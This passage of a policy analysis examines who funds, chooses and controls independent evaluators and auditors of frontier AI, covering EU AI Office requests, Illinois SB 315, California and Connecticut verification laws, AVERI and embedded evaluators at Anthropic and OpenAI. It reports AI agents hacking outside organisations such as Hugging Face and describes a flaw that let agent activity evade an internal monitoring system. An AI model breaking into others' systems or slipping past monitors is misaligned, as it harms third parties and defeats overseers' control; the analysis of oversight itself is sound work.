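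This funding also creates a legal risk, because a company fighting a fine in court would cite the fact that campaigners for stricter AI regulation had paid for the test as a sign of bias. Founders Pledge says openly that it wants the rules to be enforceable, and it also funds a British think tank to build public support for the UK's AI safety institutions. A judge might not care if the test was sound, but the Office would be in a stronger position if it disclosed every funder of a test before using it and had its own staff repeat the important runs.

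Other sources of money are not obviously better. A developer has a direct interest in the result, whereas donors to Founders Pledge mostly do not, as far as outsiders can tell, though the charity does not name the individuals behind these grants. The simplest solution would be for the EU to pay. The two manipulation grants totalled $700,000, a small sum for a regulator that can fine large technology companies 3% of their turnover.

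### The first requests for information

The Office first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after they took effect, when it sent providers a document titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, found the request more complicated than its title suggested. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their safety duties.

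The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests for information, but she did not name them. The Commission asked how they prevented people or AI from stealing a model and how they monitored its use after release. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators and what they did with safety recommendations from outsiders. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

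In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds details from that report. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. It is unclear whether these were the August requests or later ones.

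The Commission has since asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, which had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result, according to a report relayed in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

None of this coverage attributes the requests to a non-profit's test. The obvious causes are the incidents and the start of the Office's powers. METR, which advises the Office under contract, could have influenced the questions in private, but there is no public evidence that it did. FAR.AI's manipulation results do not appear in the reported questions.

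The Office's questions about outside evaluators could still help non-profits. Until August, a developer that gave METR or Apollo poor access risked little more than criticism. Now it may have to explain its decision to a regulator that can fine it. The Office had good reason to ask even without prompting from evaluators, because outside testing is already part of the Code.

### Whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing

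Lawyers disagree about whether the Office can act on these incidents. Some argue that it cannot, because the agents were still being tested and the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. If they are right, a developer could lose control of an unreleased model without breaking the Act, however much damage the model did.

The text of the Act contains two good replies. First, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's systems were part of the real world. Second, Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. That requirement would make little sense if everything before release were exempt.

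OpenAI could answer that an escape is an accident and that it never meant to run a real-world test. It could also argue that the duty in Article 55 begins only once a model is on the market. The exemption would help OpenAI much less if the model involved was already on sale in the EU. The timing of the Hugging Face attack is a smaller obstacle. The attack happened in July, before the Office could enforce the rules, but the duties for new models had applied since August 2025.

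cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from a European think tank, asks the Commission to clarify how it will treat serious incidents that occur before release. It compares AI with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on scheduled ones, and doubts whether the Office has the mandate and resources to do the same. It also points out that everything the public knows about the attack depends on what two companies chose to disclose.

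### Getting access to the strongest models

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also had to wait for access to Anthropic's Mythos 5, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. It got access three months after Anthropic released the model to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). ENISA is separate from the AI Office and cannot enforce the rules for general-purpose models, so the delay does not show that Anthropic refused a formal request from the Office.

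The Office's private tests would be of little use without a model to run them on. Article 92 lets the Office insist on access, but a model that a developer offers only to a few partners outside Europe may not count as being on the EU market. The Office would then probably have to ask for access as a favour, as METR does.

Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading developers, according to Martino Lena. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three European non-profits (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) instead want the EU to be able to check what companies report about their evaluation results and computing power, because the strictest duties still depend on the companies' own declarations. They also want the Commission to follow its requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. By late November, the only publicly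 known action the Commission had taken against OpenAI and Anthropic was to ask them questions.

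## Illinois, California and AVERI: from voluntary evaluation to audits required by law

In the United States, California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, but it doesn't assign anyone outside the company to check that they do. Illinois adopted a law in July 2026 that requires the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028, to make that check. California and Connecticut have also given evaluators a legal status but don't require developers to use them.

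### What an Illinois auditor checks

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The audit requirement applies to developers that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning, and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A start-up that trained such a model but did not exceed the revenue threshold would have to publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, but would not need an auditor.

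From January 2028, large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Illinois defines these risks much as SB 53 does. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer tests for dangerous abilities, protects unreleased models from theft, uses outside evaluators and controls the models its own staff use.

The auditor checks compliance with the section of the Act that contains these duties. That section also requires a risk summary with each new model, regular reports to the state on the risks of internal use, and truthful public statements about safety. The audit does not cover the duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours or the protections for whistleblowers, which are in other sections. The law firm Cooley's guide, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), describes an audit of compliance with the whole Act,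 which is broader than the Act's text requires.

The Act does not require the auditor to test a model. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the audit "relatively modest" because it checks whether a developer follows its own framework, not whether the safeguards are good enough. A developer could promise to spend one day testing each model's hacking abilities, do so and get a clean report, even if one day is far too short. The centre also points out that nobody can audit a vague commitment, such as that a company "may" ask outside experts for advice. Illinois therefore gives companies the same reason as California does to write vague frameworks.

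An audit of this kind would still have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project could use only what OpenAI had published. An Illinois auditor could have asked for records of how widely OpenAI's staff used the model and what protections it had in place. But OpenAI would have been paying the auditor, who would also have had to decide what the company's ambiguous wording about misalignment safeguards meant.

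SB 315 covers only catastrophes, so its audit has little bearing on the everyday harms that Aithos tests for. Another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, combined audits of large developers with child protection plans for chatbot providers.

### What the public and the state can read

The developer must give its auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it has published. It can require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking.

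The auditor then signs a report on whether the developer has "substantially complied". The report must describe any material deviation and the developer's reasons for it, assess the company's internal controls, and explain the auditor's methods. The developer has 30 days to publish the report with a short summary.

These terms are better for the public than the ones METR has usually worked under. The developer cannot veto the report, and it breaks the law if it does not have an audit. It can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the redacted information.

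State officials also receive the redacted version. Legislators seem to have expected officials to hold some unredacted reports, since the Act exempts those reports from freedom-of-information requests. But it gives officials no clear right to demand them. An attorney general who suspected that a developer had redacted an embarrassing finding might have to go to court to see it.

An unfavourable report has no automatic consequence. The auditor can't delay a release or impose a fine, and only the attorney general can sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The EU's maximum is 3% of turnover, which would be $15 million for a company with $500 million in revenue, the least a large developer can have. The report could still be used as evidence against the developer, and Cooley warns its clients that audits may become "roadmaps for regulators".

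The audit will also go out of date quickly. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, according to a figure cited in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, a yearly audit would have to cover about six releases, most of which would already have been on sale for months.

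Technology trade groups fought the audit requirement, while Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill. The trade group NetChoice objected that the auditing profession "lacks the infrastructure". That is true for now, because the Act tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which accountants have but AI evaluators mostly don't. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replies that the profession has until 2028 to prepare, and that a legal deadline will encourage people to develop the standards. It also reports that New York passed a similar requirement, then removed it after months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry.

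NetChoice's conclusion that no company can realistically comply is less convincing. The more likely problem in 2028 is that companies will comply with superficial audits, which are easier to pass off as proper ones when standards are missing.

### When an auditor counts as independent

StateScoop reports that the governor's office calls Illinois the first state to require outside evaluations by auditors "without financial conflicts of interest". The Act's rule is narrower, barring a developer from hiring an auditor if either has "a financial interest in the other party". The developer may still pay the auditor, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result.

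The Illinois General Assembly did not define "financial interest". Shares are the obvious case, so an evaluator that invests in AI companies, as Epoch does, would probably have to sell its shares in a developer before auditing it. Other cases are harder:

- An auditor might also sell the developer advice on how to improve its safety procedures. The Act contains no explicit ban on this.
- A non-profit might receive free use of the developer's models, worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.
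- The lead auditor might own shares personally. The report must disclose conflicts of interest among the audit staff, but the Act does not say that a person with shares must stand aside.
- A single developer might provide nearly all of the auditor's income. Illinois sets no cap like FAR.AI's.

The biggest conflict of interest, which the Act expressly permits, is that the developer chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. No rule requires a developer to change auditors after some years or stops an auditor from taking a job at the company it has just audited.

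*Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* reports that Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a non-profit that supported the bill, expects developers to be able to use the four big accounting firms. He also thinks they might use members of the AI Evaluator Forum, such as METR and AVERI. An accounting firm could lose one AI company as a client without serious financial harm. It could also meet the Act's requirement for technical experience by hiring contractors, but it would then depend on the same small group of specialists as everyone else.

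Some non-profits with strict funding rules would have trouble taking on audits required by law. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, so it would have to change its policy or ask its donors to cover the cost of a duty that the law places on developers. If such non-profits do neither, evaluators that accept company money will do the audits.

### California and Connecticut

California began by regulating the auditors. In September 2026 it enacted SB 813, under which its Government Operations Agency designates independent verification organisations (IVOs) to check AI systems against set criteria. An applicant must show "expertise, independence, and documented methods", as Kalkar and colleagues quote the law. The agency has until January 2028 to set up certification, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. A companion law, AB 1405, requires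 AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Neither law requires developers to hire an IVO or an auditor.

| Law | Who must undergo a check | What the state does about evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers, every year from 2028 | Sets conditions, but does not license or choose auditors |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Designates organisations that meet its criteria |
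| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Keeps a register of AI auditors |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Nobody | Approves up to five organisations for a pilot |

A voluntary system mostly attracts companies that expect to do well. A developer with a dangerous model can choose not to seek verification, and the public will learn nothing from that choice unless verification becomes normal. Designation is still useful, because it gives customers, insurers and other states a list of vetted evaluators. California will have such a list, but it won't require developers to be evaluated. If Illinois, which requires audits but has no vetted auditors, made its developers choose from a similar list, vetted evaluators would carry out the required audits.

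Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May 2026, gives companies a reason to volunteer for assessment. It lets approved IVOs assess AI systems against risk standards that the state sets, and a company that passes can use the verification as evidence if it is sued. For example, if a job applicant claimed that a recruitment tool discriminated against her, the tool's maker could show the court that an approved IVO had checked it against Connecticut's standards.

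This could attract far more companies than a certificate with no legal value. It also makes a favourable result worth more, which gives companies more reason to seek a lenient verifier. A court should therefore ask what the organisation tested. Verification that a tool is secure against hackers is little evidence that it treats applicants fairly. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and use that the evaluator examined.

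Two federal proposals would go further than any of these states' laws. A discussion draft of June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have federally licensed IVOs audit frontier models twice a year, protect those organisations from most lawsuits and override some state AI laws. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would also require assessments every six months. Illinois can let developers comply with a federal audit law instead of its own if Congress passes one that is at least as strict.

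### AVERI's rules on money

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a non-profit that campaigns to make outside audits of advanced AI normal. Its co-founder and director, Miles Brundage, used to lead policy research at OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that AVERI launched in January 2026 and had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work.

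AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts donations from the companies' other current and former employees. METR no longer takes such donations. Brundage told Fortune that these donors were people "who know where the bodies are buried". They may also own shares in the companies, so their money can still tie AVERI to the industry, but a junior engineer has much less reason than a chief executive to want an audit to go well.

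MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that AVERI also accepts API credits, which let it use models free of charge, from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 worth of credits, all from OpenAI, according to the California State Senate page. Without free credits, an auditor would need a much larger budget, but accepting them makes it dependent on the company it is auditing.

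In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage names AVERI's larger donors and states that none provides most of its money. They include Coefficient Giving (Epoch's main funder), the charity Fathom, and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance business.

### Four levels of assurance

AVERI's founding paper, *Frontier AI Auditing*, has 48 authors, among them staff of METR, Apollo, Epoch and Fathom. It proposes that every audit state how far readers can rely on it, using four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, an auditor relies heavily on information the company supplies and can mainly describe one system. At the higher levels, the auditor accepts less of that information without checking it and examines the company as a whole.

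Suppose a developer claims that it monitors every AI agent its staff use. The conclusions in this table illustrate what an auditor might be able to say about that claim at each level.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Possible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limited access and mostly the company's own information | The monitoring software caught most of the misbehaviour that we staged |
| 2 | More internal information and a wider look at the company | Records and staff interviews indicate that the software runs in the main departments |
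| 3 | Fewer of the company's statements, across all relevant systems | Our own checks confirm that it covers the agents we could identify |
| 4 | Enough verification to rule out significant deception | The company is not hiding a group of unmonitored agents |

The paper describes Level 1 as the best of current practice and recommends it as a minimum for frontier AI, with Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Such labels would help readers tell METR's reviews apart, since they differed greatly in how much access METR had.

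The Illinois audit looks closest to Level 2, because the auditor can see internal documents and must assess the company's controls. AVERI's paper goes further than the Illinois requirements by recommending that auditors judge a company against industry best practice as well as its own policies. It also recommends standard contracts to stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, and a waiting period before anyone moves between an auditor and a developer, in either direction.

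### Testing Gemini without showing Google the questions

In August 2026 AVERI published a pilot that addressed the problem, familiar from FrontierMath, of a developer seeing the test questions. An evaluator normally has to send its questions to the developer's computers, because the developer will almost never hand over the model itself.

AVERI and Google used a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner should be unable to read. Both sides first approved the code that would run there. Google then sent in its model and AVERI sent in its questions, both encrypted. The model answered inside the enclave, and only AVERI could decrypt the answers and grade them. Google DeepMind's account, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), compares the aim to stopping a student from seeing an exam in advance. The non-profit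 OpenMined supplied the software. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test the same way, with its own questions.

AVERI knew and accepted that some of Google's code stayed hidden from it. The enclave was in Google's cloud, and Google's own services helped to verify that it was secure. AVERI therefore still had to trust Google in places, as MINT Research explains. The extra computing cost was under 5%, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review.

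The test used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model that had been on general sale for a year. AVERI gave its findings to Google in confidence, and nobody published a safety score, so the pilot shows that the method works, but the public learned nothing about whether the model is safe. The pilot also tested only a model's answers, whereas an Illinois auditor will examine a company and spend more time on meeting minutes, testing schedules and staff interviews. An enclave doesn't help much with those.

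### AVERI's own interest

AVERI endorsed the bill that became SB 315. It also proposes laws on auditing, develops tools for auditors and runs pilots. Its staff helped write the AI Evaluator Forum's first standard, and Wisor named AVERI among the groups that developers might hire under the Illinois law.

Brundage says that AVERI is a think tank and is "not trying to be the auditors exactly". AVERI's rule against taking money from companies supports this, because it means AVERI could not charge a developer for an Illinois audit. He also says that AVERI took no payment for the Google pilot.

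AVERI still has an interest in compulsory audits, because they will make it easier for an organisation devoted to auditing to raise money and attract staff. Whoever writes the accepted standards will also have a lot of influence over the profession. Some of AVERI's donors stand to gain too. Insurers need reliable information about the risks they cover, and AVERI wants insurance prices to take audits into account. Fathom promotes IVOs and campaigned for SB 813. Fathom's *Open Letter* says it takes no money from corporations, so its stake is mainly in the success of its idea.

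Compulsory audits may still be good policy, and people who understand auditing are bound to be among those who propose them. But legislators should ask somebody without a stake whether the audits are worth their cost. AVERI could also make its position clearer by promising not to carry out audits under laws it has campaigned for or standards its staff have written. As a think tank that doesn't want to be an auditor, it would lose little by making that promise.

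### How the credit-rating agencies went wrong

Many of the mortgage securities that failed in the 2008 crisis had top ratings from agencies the banks had hired. The banks wanted AAA, the highest rating, because investors relied on it instead of examining the mortgages. If one agency refused to give that rating, a bank could go to another, as Kalkar and colleagues recount.

Under this issuer-pays arrangement, ratings can be too generous even if no agency is dishonest. Suppose four auditors consider an ambiguous line in a developer's framework, and each independently has a 20% chance of reading it the way the developer would like. An auditor picked at random will favour the developer 20% of the time. If the developer can sound out all four and hire the most agreeable, the chance that at least one is on its side is

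1 − (1 − 0.2)⁴ = 0.59

The developer has almost tripled its chances by choosing among honest opinions. Over time the auditors would also notice which opinions win contracts.

Illinois has partly closed this route by requiring a developer to publish every audit report it receives, so the developer can't collect several reports and publish only one. But it can still ask possible auditors how they would approach the work before it hires one, and it can replace a strict auditor the following year.

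Official approval does not solve the problem. The government also designated the rating agencies, which made investors more willing to trust them. A state-endorsed Californian IVO that depends on developers for its income would have the same weakness.

### Who should pay, and who should choose

The main proposals for reform all make developers pay, and differ mainly in who chooses the auditor.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses | What could still fail |
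|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | Auditors go easy on a client to keep it |
| A board that oversees auditors | The developer, plus a fee for the board | The developer | The board checks only some audits, and only afterwards |
| A compulsory pooled fund | All covered developers, through fees | An independent administrator | Politicians or industry gain control of the administrator |
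| A voluntary industry fund | The developers that join | The fund | Companies leave or stop paying |

The board has an American model in the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 to inspect auditors' work after Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned millions in consulting fees from the company and overlooked signs of fraud. Congress also barred auditors from selling some other services to the companies they audit. Companies still hire their own auditors, but they also pay a compulsory fee that funds the PCAOB.

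*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a similar "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation. An auditor that ignored an obvious breach to please one client would then risk its whole business, which is a strong deterrent if inspections are frequent. But the board would need clear standards to inspect against, which AI auditing lacks. Until they exist, an auditor could defend almost any lenient judgement as reasonable.

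Kalkar and colleagues would stop developers from choosing their own evaluators. Under their plan, a law would make companies pay into a fund according to the evaluation work their models require. IVOs would bid for each evaluation with a written plan, and an independent committee would pick one on expertise first and price second. A company could object that an evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, but it could not pick a replacement. The fund would pay for completed stages of work whatever the result and keep a reserve for repeating doubtful tests.

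This is the best answer to the rating-agency problem, because an evaluator would gain nothing by pleasing the company it tests. The plan also allows an evaluator to report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer could no longer pass by withholding information.

The plan has its own weaknesses. The evaluators would now need to please the administrator, and a governor or a group of developers could try to fill that office with allies. There are also few qualified evaluators, and many share friends and former employers with the developers' staff, so an assigned evaluator might still hope for a job at the company. The plan also calls for several new institutions, including a body to approve IVOs, another to certify individual evaluators and an authority to settle disputes, which is a lot to set up for what would at first be a handful of large developers.

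Kalkar and her co-authors want IVOs to examine everyday uses of AI as well as catastrophic risks. Their argument is sound, since most people are more likely to encounter a biased recruitment tool than a rogue model. But they work for organisations that evaluate AI, and two of them run a project that tests everyday uses, so a wider remit would also bring more work to groups like theirs.

A voluntary fund could start sooner. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggested that leading companies each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. By their figures, that was about $10 million to $50 million per company. The lower amount is roughly the value of the European Commission's entire three-year tender for outside tests. An independent non-profit would run the fund, select the assessors and move them between companies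 after a set period.

A company could stop paying after a harsh assessment, and the assessors would know it. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, is partly protected from this. Meta cannot take back the $130 million it put into a trust for the board, so a single unwelcome ruling doesn't threaten the board's budget. But the board still needs Meta to top up the trust from time to time. An AI fund paid for several years in advance would be safer than one that relies on yearly contributions, though no such fund can compel a company that never joined.

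A simpler change would be to borrow from British financial regulation. The Financial Conduct Authority can order a review of a firm by an outside expert, choose the expert itself and make the firm pay. Brundage has suggested much the same principle for AI, that companies "can pay but not select". Illinois could adopt it by having a state agency assign each developer an auditor from an approved list, without setting up a fund or waiting for Congress. The agency would need staff who can tell a good auditor from a bad one. The Act requires the agency to report by January 2029 on developments in AI safety and to recommend any amendments, so it could propose the change in that report.

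## Anthropic's and OpenAI's embedded evaluators: who controls access and publication

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access close to an employee's. This arrangement was to start sooner than the audits Illinois will first require in 2028, and is more intrusive. By December a six-person team from METR had started at Anthropic, which had also agreed to pay the consultancy Accenture for similar work. OpenAI had arranged for six people from Apollo Research to work there for four months. These embedded evaluators can see far more than the public can, but the companies choose them and can remove confidential material from what the evaluators publish.

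### What the two companies promised

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the first promise in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted every leading developer to give ongoing access to a team of outside evaluators, such as METR. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), a critical newsletter article, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic is "unilaterally committing to this step now".

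Amodei called embedding evaluators the key step in verifying any agreement between developers about the pace of AI development. If two rivals agree to slow down, each needs stronger evidence than a press release to know that the other has done so.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then also promised evaluators employee-like access. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that only Amodei committed Anthropic to a continuing arrangement. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support without committing their companies to anything.

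Kalkar and colleagues attribute the promises to growing public and political pressure. After the Hugging Face attack in July, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its own models, and in August the press reported a similar incident involving a Meta model. In each case the model was undergoing internal testing, which outside evaluators rarely see.

Before Amodei's essay, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a joint standards body, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, traces those talks to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis proposed an American-led body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the US securities industry regulates its own brokers.

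Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with the US government. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the accord as a pledge by companies to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. As described, the accord commits Anthropic to less than Amodei had promised, because an ordinary yearly audit would satisfy it.

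### What outsiders can learn only from inside

The best argument for embedding evaluators is that some evidence exists only inside the company. In a typical outside test, the evaluator sends questions to a model over the internet and reads the answers. This can show whether the model knows how to hack, but not what the developer's own AI agents have permission to do, whether anyone monitors them, or what happens after a monitoring system raises an alarm.

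In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks testing part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. Charnock and colleagues report that the work uncovered several weaknesses Anthropic had not known about. One could make the system misclassify agents' activity, so that the activity was much less likely to be monitored. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

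If Anthropic had built a copy of the system for METR to test remotely, METR would have struggled to tell whether the copy matched the original, and the copy would have gone out of date whenever Anthropic's engineers changed the original. A published safety policy would have been even less help, since a company can't disclose a weakness it hasn't found. METR has since done the same kind of work on OpenAI's monitoring.

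On-site evaluators can also gather evidence from staff by attending meetings and asking engineers follow-up questions the same afternoon. Charnock and colleagues expect some employees to tell these evaluators about worries they have not raised with their managers.

Evaluators who work on site can still have limited access. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They asked how the company had assembled its data and requested a fuller set of transcripts, but they could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

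Developers also benefit from embedding. Evaluators who already know the systems and have signed the necessary agreements can start work soon after an incident. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so a company could save money if an evaluator found such a weakness first.

### Accenture: an evaluator that is also a customer

Anthropic announced its first embedding partnership on 18 September. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) names Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as the lead. Faculty's staff will test models and their safeguards, try to make the models misbehave, and assess their alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to expand this kind of work.

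One billion dollars is about fourteen times what METR raised in its best-known fundraising drive, which covered the six months to August 2026. The comparison is loose, because the expected investment in "capacity" may pay for training and software as well as evaluations. Still, a consultancy with no public role in earlier tests of frontier models could soon have more money for such tests than any non-profit.

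Anthropic pays for the work directly. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company says in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better but that neither exists yet. Stanciuc adds that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

The second tie is more awkward because it means Accenture is not strictly a third party. The firm also advises other businesses on using AI. If Faculty found Claude unsafe for wide use, Accenture would have to explain why so many of its own staff relied on it. But Accenture, like a big accounting firm, could survive losing one AI client.

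A few months earlier, Anthropic had proposed federal legislation that would set a higher standard. According to The Decoder's summary, large developers would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. Evaluators would also be rated and assigned to companies, to stop developers from choosing a lenient one. Accenture appears not to meet the first requirement, and the second would rule out a developer choosing its own evaluator, as Anthropic did with Accenture.

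Anthropic could have chosen a firm that was not a major customer even though, as it can fairly reply, no assignment system exists.

### METR and the other evaluators

On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR had begun work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's six evaluators received company equipment and workspace. They have almost the same access to tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to a Japanese news article, 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. METR takes no payment for such work.

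Anthropic also named SecureBio as an evaluator and said it was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

SecureBio has the same conflict of interest as FAR.AI, its partner in the EU AI Office's consortium on weapons risks, because the Office may test Anthropic. Like FAR.AI, it should say whether different people do its work with Anthropic and its work for the Office.

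Anthropic's stated criteria for evaluators include independence and expertise in testing advanced models. An evaluator should hold no shares in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial criterion fairly well, apart from its free use of models. Whether Accenture meets the operational criterion depends on how easily its programmers could work without Claude Code.

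OpenAI announced its pilot with Apollo later, in November. It also plans to let outside groups test models during training, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). That would be an improvement on testing in the last days before release, because a developer can still change a model easily while it is in training.

### The dispute over publication

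Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its sources were two unnamed people who knew about the negotiations.

The companies feared that embedded staff would take trade secrets to a competitor. The fear is reasonable, since a few evaluators work with several rival developers and an embedded one may overhear things unrelated to the assessment. But another person with experience of the companies told Reuters that commercially important information can overlap with what is needed to judge a model's risk. When it does, the two sides argue about what to remove.

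According to Stan, the two sources said that both companies still wanted strict control as of 5 October. One of the sources said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not fit all of its work. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decided on their own methods, findings and publications. Anthropic said it kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learned how its models worked.

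OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removed confidential details, and evaluators could say when it had made large cuts. This is a better arrangement than METR had for its GPT-5.6 Sol report in June.

Anthropic's exception for new firms is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. The right to approve a report lets Anthropic block accurate reports as well as mistaken ones. An inexperienced evaluator may well misread a result, but Anthropic could correct the mistake in a published reply. If Accenture counts as a new firm, Anthropic pays it, supplies it with software and can stop it from publishing.

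The companies also discussed having their own staff watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Observers would protect secrets, but engineers are unlikely to confide in an evaluator while a colleague representing management listens. The ban would leave fewer people able to compare companies. If it applied to whole organisations, it would also make each evaluator organisation more dependent on a single host.

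### What METR had to leave out

The first big test of the new terms came three weeks after Anthropic's October announcement, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

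Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, because if a company has found a way to make AI do more of its research, the details would be useful to a rival. Those details are also the best evidence of how fast the company's AI might improve.

METR could say that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, although METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

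When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in May, Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but removed nothing. In the autumn it had no veto over METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it removed most of the key evidence. Readers could therefore check less of the reasoning than in May, even though the formal terms had improved.

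This matters particularly because METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it. A second expert might interpret it differently. The public can't check, but a regulator or another evaluator could examine the full evidence and say whether they agree with METR. That would reveal Anthropic's secrets to a few more people, but not to its competitors.

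### Charnock and colleagues' proposed terms

Charnock and colleagues, several of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, describe what an embedded assessment should involve. They would start with how well a developer monitors its internal agents, what restrictions it places on them, and whether its models remain aligned throughout training and use.

Their terms would work as follows:

- Evaluators get the same access as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. If the company refuses a request, it must have a specific reason and tell them what it is.
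- The work is continuous, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes.
- Evaluators publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company sees it first and can remove narrowly defined sensitive information, but evaluators keep editorial control and say whether a redaction affects their conclusions.
- A senior employee is accountable for the company's response, and the company publishes which recommendations it will adopt.
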